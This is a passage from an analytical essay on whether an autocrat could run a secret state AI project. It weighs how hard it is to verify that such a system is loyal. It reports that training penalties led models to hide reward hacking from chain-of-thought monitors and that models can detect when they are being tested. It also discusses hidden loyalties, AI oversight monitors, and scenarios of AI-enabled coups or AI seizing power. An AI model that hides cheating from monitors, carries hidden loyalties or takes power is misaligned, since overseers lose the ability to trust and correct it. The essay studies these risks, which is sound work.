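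China has a secret project in a related field, chipmaking equipment. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the machine that prints the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines. Former ASML engineers had worked on the prototype under false names, and some recruits had received signing bonuses of several million yuan. Huawei coordinated the work, and Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, headed the party commission in charge. The prototype had not yet made a working chip. The false names and large rewards resemble those of earlier weapons programmes, but the project's purpose is to supply chips to AI developers.

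The UAE would struggle to hide a secret AI project from the United States, which supplies its chips and keeps an export control officer in the country. Russia has a long tradition of secret research but has struggled to equip even the public projects of its largest bank.

More of China's commercial AI work may soon be hidden from the public. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek announced that it would set criteria for restricting public access to its best models because of fears that they could cause widespread harm (The News International, *DeepSeek sets limits on open-source models as global AI safety fears intensify*, 2026). If other Chinese developers do the same, outsiders will find it harder to measure how far behind they are and to tell a cautious company from one that is working for the state.

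## Whether an AI project could be walled off in the same way

No autocrat is publicly known to be building frontier AI in secret, but one could copy the arrangements used to build the Soviet bomb. He could give a state project a guarded site, a budget nobody else may inspect and a head who reports to him alone. The table compares such a project with three historical ones.

| Condition | Soviet bomb | Iraqi uranium enrichment | Sonangol | State AI project |
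|---|---|---|---|---|
| A threat the ruler fears | The American bomb | War with Iran, but the bomb was not Saddam's top priority | Defeat in a civil war | A foreign lead in AI, if he takes it seriously |
| A patron with direct access | Beria | Hussein Kamel, from 1987 | Friends of the party's leaders, later the president's circle | Easy to appoint |
| A narrow task with a checkable result | Yes, after four years | Not until there was uranium to weigh | Yes, because the money arrived or did not | Yes for capability, no for alignment |
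| Separate money and supplies | Both, by decree | Money, but weak industry | Oil revenue and foreign partners | Money, but foreigners control the best chips |
| Able staff held by privilege or pressure | Both | Both, but too few people | Privilege | Both, though many could work abroad |
| Knowledge from abroad | A stolen design | Imported equipment | Foreign companies did much of the work | Published research and open-weight models |
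| Makers who cannot turn the product on the ruler | Largely true | Never put to the test | Largely true | Doubtful |

Three cases cannot show which of these conditions are necessary, especially since whoever lists them already knows how the cases turned out. Iraq is the most instructive case because it had much of what the Soviet project had, but its ruler had no way to check the work.

An AI project would at least partly meet most of the conditions. The ruler would mainly have trouble checking the product and stopping its makers from using it against him. Earlier rulers could mostly ignore the second problem, because a physicist who wanted to threaten Stalin with an atomic bomb would have needed an aircraft, a crew and cooperative guards.

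### Checking capability and checking alignment

An autocrat with no technical training could judge fairly well how capable his AI was. Developers can prepare a model for published tests, but a government has plenty of unpublished work to try it on. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a trial of this kind from November 2026, in which six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from the research group's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

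Alignment is much harder to test because it includes how a system behaves in situations that its developers did not try. An autocrat would care most about those situations, such as whether the AI would still obey him during a coup in which several people claimed to be the lawful ruler. He could not stage a real coup to test this. Rulers have the same difficulty with generals, but they can at least examine a general's long career, whereas a new AI model may be only a few months old.

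Good behaviour in one setting often fails to carry over to another. Jack Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an experiment on the same question. The researchers gave a model about the size of o4-mini extra training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI, then trained it further in the usual way. In conversation, both kinds of document improved its behaviour by about the same amount. When the model carried out tasks by itself, as an agent, neither kind made a measurable difference. In unfamiliar settings, the later reinforcement learning, which rewards a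 model for results, outweighed the effect of the documents.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had more success with older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. A ruler who saw only the test scores could easily have chosen the worse method.

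Supervisors can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which its penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered this reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the result as a reason the company does not penalise what a model writes there. The run was small and did not contribute to any product.

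*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Over the course of the run, words connected with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. A supervisor who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a similar run without the penalty on written reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed about constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

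Written reasoning may become a poorer guide even without such mistakes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. According to *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, models can also increasingly detect that they are in a test, which makes a good result harder to interpret. Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead, but few people know how, and a ruler who relied on this method would have to trust them.

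Other evidence is more encouraging. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to correct ten known failings, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had not used and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

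An autocrat's project could copy published methods like these, just as Soviet physicists copied the American bomb. But Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failings that public tests can measure. They cite a warning that automated researchers can be dangerous where people cannot reliably judge the work, because mistakes may pass unnoticed. People cannot reliably judge whether an AI would stay loyal in a coup. Anthropic (2026) still found some serious misbehaviour when it looked for it that summer, in simulations covering models from six developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot.

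A ruler can therefore see quickly whether his AI is becoming more powerful, but may wait years to learn whether it is safe to rely on. His staff would know this, so they would have good reason to spend their time on the results he could see.

### Who would report bad news

Iraqi scientists knew they had missed a deadline, yet they hid their delays from Saddam for years. A researcher who found signs that the ruler's AI was unreliable would often have only a doubt to report, and colleagues might honestly disagree about it. An impatient patron might take the warning for an excuse, or for the kind of deliberate delay that Hussein Kamel threatened to punish with prison.

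As in Iraq, a scientist has reason to hide a problem if it is unlikely enough to be discovered. A bomb project has a test date, when the problem will almost certainly come out, but a flaw in an AI system may appear only in a crisis years later, when nobody can prove who knew about it. If the chance of discovery is 2 per cent, the penalty for lying must be at least 50 times the penalty for admitting the problem. A ruler cannot impose a penalty that much harsher if people who admit failure already go to prison.

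Companies in democracies also miss and hide problems. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error at Anthropic that exposed about 8 per cent of a model's written reasoning to the system that scored it in training. Google's small run had shown this kind of mistake to be harmful. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected three models. But Anthropic reported it voluntarily, and an outside group could then criticise the company in public. Google and Anthropic both have commercial reasons to play down bad news and may not have published all of it, but their employees did not risk prison by writing these reports.

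A walled-off project would have no such outside critics. Stalin's 1945 decree forbade anyone to ask about the atomic project without special permission, and a ruler who feared foreign spies would probably impose a similar rule on an AI project. He would then depend on critics inside the project.

Beria dealt with this problem by giving two teams the same task. That works well when the task has a right answer, but two AI teams that used the same tests could overlook the same flaw. Each team would also have an interest in exaggerating the other's faults, and under Saddam many agencies blamed one another.

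The ruler could also forgive honest failure, as Kim Jong Un did with his rocket engineers, but the staff would have to believe that he would. Kim could easily forgive failed launches because everyone could see when a rocket exploded, so a confession would have added little. An AI project would need the ruler to reward people for finding faults that nobody else had noticed, and to keep doing so when the faults delayed something he badly wanted.

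### The project's head as a rival

Most weapons scientists had little to offer a plotter, but the head of an AI project may have a lot. If a plot depends on AI, the project's head knows better than almost anyone whether the plot can work, and rivals would pay a great deal for their help.

In the earlier worked example, an uninformed vizier's price fell from 8 to 3 when the probability of a strong enemy rose from 0.3 to 0.6. AI could cause such a rise if it let a small group do what used to take thousands of people.

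A vizier who reads the enemy correctly nine times in ten was already cheap to bribe at 1.8, and will now betray the ruler for about 1.2. If bribes vary as before, with an average of 2, the ruler's total risk of falling changes as follows.

| How often the vizier reads the enemy correctly | Enemy strong with probability 0.3 | Probability 0.6 | Probability 0.6, with the reward for loyalty doubled |
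|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.3% | 36.7% | 32.9% |
| 75% | 11.7% | 34.6% | 25.6% |
| 90% | 14.1% | 35.3% | 23.1% |
| 100% | 18.2% | 36.4% | 22.1% |

At 0.6 it hardly matters whom the ruler appoints, because a poorly informed vizier misses more of the dangers, a well-informed one betrays the ruler more often, and the two effects almost cancel out. Doubling the reward for loyalty makes a larger difference and turns the best-informed vizier into the safest choice. A ruler willing to reward loyalty enough could therefore appoint a very able head.

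But a rival could also pay more. Control of a powerful AI system might be worth so much that no salary or country house could match a share in it. If the average bribe also doubles, to 4, the risk from the perfectly informed vizier returns to 36.4 per cent.

All of this assumes that AI helps plotters more than it helps the ruler. Nobody has measured whether it does, and a ruler could use AI to watch his officials. If this surveillance cut the probability of a strong enemy to 0.15, the uninformed vizier's price would rise to 18. The ruler's safety would then depend on keeping control of the AI, and the head of the AI project would be the person best able to take that control from him.

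Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, illustrates this danger with a story set in the United States in 2030. A scientist heads a single government project to build AI far more capable than people. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and the armed forces come to depend on what these systems design. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the scientist takes power. The story assumes AI much more capable than any that existed at the time. Davidson and his colleagues argue that the danger does not depend on a country's political system. Soviet leaders arrested Beria in 1953 largely because he controlled the secret police, but the scientist in the story needs no police force to take power.

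Egorov and Sonin's vizier betrays his ruler to somebody else, whereas this scientist wants to rule. His case is closer to the model by Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja, in which some rulers do without a deputy, as Idi Amin did. An autocrat could likewise run the AI project himself, but he would have to judge the work without an expert he trusted.

Dividing authority is a more practical precaution. Forethought recommends that governments obtain military AI from several independent developers and ensure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. The advice is meant for democracies, where it would also restrain the head of state. An autocrat might accept using several developers, since rulers often split their armies to prevent coups, but he would be very unlikely to accept a limit on his own command.

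### AI workers in place of officials

So far the ruler's AI has made his old problem worse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also describe how it might remove the problem altogether.

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight for him, officials to carry out his orders and workers to keep the economy going. Each group can refuse, desert or strike, and this limits what he can do. AI that surpassed human experts, together with capable robots, could take over their work. Developers could make these systems obey one person, and a head of state could justify asking for this on the grounds that he already commands the armed forces. He would then need very few supporters, and could eventually replace even those who had helped him.

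AI that was both capable and loyal would end an autocrat's trade-off between loyalty and competence. An AI general could be as able as the best human general, but it would have no family, following or future under the next ruler. If it really was loyal, bribes would not work on it. The ruler could staff every office with competent, obedient AI, so he would not need to protect a few competent agencies from a mediocre state.

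In its report, Forethought does not present this as the normal outcome. It expects developers to face pressure to make AI follow the law, particularly in the armed forces, but warns that a war or another emergency could weaken that pressure. Developers in an autocracy would face less of this pressure to begin with, because the ruler can change the law.

The argument requires AI that can replace nearly everyone, including the people who build it. Developers have not built such AI yet, though they are getting closer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) tries to track how much of the development work AI already does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company took about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied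 how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's share on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

By this measure Claude led about 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but it did none of the measured work entirely alone. Claude did the rating itself, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. The increase over six months is more reliable, unless the ratings also became more generous.

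Google was more reserved the following month. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole, and reports that people remain involved even where AI has taken over parts of the work. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, was saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true if AI helps a great deal with some parts of the work while people still set the pace of the rest.

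An autocrat starting a project at the end of 2026 would therefore still need human researchers, and probably good ones. He might need fewer each year, but the last to become unnecessary would be those who decide what to build and judge whether it works. In Egorov and Sonin's terms, these researchers are also the best informed, so he would be left with the subordinates he had most reason to fear.

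### Who would check that the AI was loyal

The main reply to the idea of perfectly loyal AI workers is that someone competent has to confirm their loyalty. A ruler who cannot read the code must take someone else's word that the system obeys him rather than the engineer who trained it. Forethought accepts that hidden loyalties could be very hard to detect, and recommends independent auditors with access to a model's internals, its training data and the code that produced it.

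In an autocracy the ruler would choose those auditors. They would have to be good enough to find a hidden loyalty, which would make them valuable to anyone who had planted one. The trade-off would then apply to a few dozen auditors instead of thousands of officers. This could still work in the ruler's favor, since he can watch and reward a few dozen people much more closely than an army. But each of their mistakes would matter more, because a flaw they missed would be present in every copy of the AI system, while a disloyal colonel may take only his regiment over to the other side.

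AI can do some of the checking. Anthropic has publicly described how it oversees its own agents, and IT之家 reports the figures. One system checks actions before the agents carry them out. In August 2026 it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 records a week, of which people examine roughly the 50 most urgent. A small staff can apparently supervise a very large number of AI agents, as long as the system that chooses what the staff read is reliable. A ruler who did not trust the developers would also need to know who built that system.

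The AI might also be loyal to nobody. Forethought warns that people could stage a coup with AI that only appeared to share their aims, hold power for a while, and then lose it to the AI. A ruler who replaced his army with such a system would have no officers left to call on.

Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. An autocrat could invite foreign experts on similar terms, and they would have less reason than his own subjects to tell him what he wanted to hear. But he would be showing his most secret project to people whose governments might be his enemies and might prefer his AI to fail. Gulf rulers accepted a similar dependence on foreigners in oil, but their foreign partners wanted the business to succeed.

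### Chips, open models and foreign jobs

Stalin could order the state planners to give the atomic project whatever it needed. Few rulers could do the same for AI, because the most advanced chips come from foreign companies that need their governments' permission to sell them. China trains its models with fewer chips than its developers want. Russia has turned to smugglers, and the UAE's main AI company may have to become an American company to keep its supply. In such cases the project depends on a foreign government as well as on the ruler. That government can attach conditions to every shipment and may insist on inspections that the ruler would never let his own ministries carry out.

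A shortage of chips also makes some of the remedies harder to carry out. Two competing teams would have to share the supply or wait for each other. Safety research would, in principle, suffer less because it usually needs far less computing power than training a leading model, as Anthropic pointed out when it published its figures. A ruler might still neglect it if he thought every chip used for it put him further behind.

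Open-weight models are a partial way around these limits. A state project can download one and adapt it without repeating the most expensive training, as Yandex and the UAE's researchers did with Alibaba's models. The best open-weight models trail the leading American models by three to eight months, which would be good enough for many purposes. The ruler would need engineers who could adapt a model, but not necessarily people who could invent one.

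But his rivals could download the same model. He would also be relying on a foreign developer's alignment training, and could not be sure what else the developer had put in the model. Forethought lists foreign adversaries among those who might plant a hidden loyalty. If his own engineers trained the model further, they might undo some of its good behaviour, since OpenAI found that later training can outweigh earlier training. OpenAI did not test a government adapting a foreign model, so it is uncertain how much would be lost. The supply of such models may also shrink, now that DeepSeek intends to restrict access to its best ones.

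Keeping staff is easier than obtaining chips, although good AI researchers can find work in several countries, a choice few Soviet physicists had. China already requires many of its leading specialists to ask permission before they travel. A ruler could go further and put them in a closed city, with good flats and schools for their children. The Soviet Union and North Korea did this successfully, but with people who already worked on weapons. Talented students may avoid a field if success in it means losing their passports.

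The freedom to leave may also help a ruler learn the truth about a project. An Iraqi physicist, who could not leave, could only admit a delay or hide it. A physicist who is free to leave can also resign, and even a ruler who understood nothing about the work would see several resignations in a month as a sign of trouble. Closing the border keeps the expertise in the country but removes that sign.

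### How far an autocrat could get

A walled-off AI project would be most feasible in a country like China, under a ruler who fears a foreign lead in AI more than he fears his own officials. China has many trained people and several competing companies. Its generals' careers suggest that leaders care more about skill when they face a foreign threat. A patron like Nie Rongzhen, who persuaded his party to trust its experts, could protect researchers who brought bad news. The ruler could begin with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as designing chips, and keep the AI out of the army and the police until he had better evidence about it. Companies outside the project could examine its models and would have no reason to flatter the project's head.

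This version is feasible largely because it is only partly walled off. It has outside reviewers, several developers and a limited purpose, so it is closer to China's present industry plus a protected laboratory than to Beria's project. A ruler who wanted total secrecy would have to give up most of these advantages.

One argument against this is that success would give the ruler more reason to interfere. Protected organisations often do well as long as the ruler can leave them alone. The Bank of Uganda lost its freedom when Museveni needed money for an election, and interrogators came to China's weapons base after its hydrogen bomb had worked. Advanced AI could help a ruler watch his enemies, influence the public and perhaps command his troops. The more it could do for him, the riskier it would be to leave it to people he did not fully trust, so he might replace an able head with a trusted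 relative, such as a son-in-law.

An AI project would also have to keep its standards for decades, as a central bank does, through changes of patron and eventually of ruler. The Soviet project had to hold together for only four years to produce its first bomb, and the 1949 test showed that the design worked. An AI developer releases new models every few months, and each one has to be checked again. Secret weapons projects give little guidance on maintaining standards for decades, and central banks have not had to do it in secret.

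On this evidence, an autocrat with China's resources could probably build very capable AI inside a protected state project, while one with Russia's or the UAE's would depend on foreign chips and other people's models. Neither could reliably find out whether the system would obey him in a crisis. He might use it anyway, because a ruler who already distrusts his generals may prefer an AI he cannot check to officers he expects to betray him.
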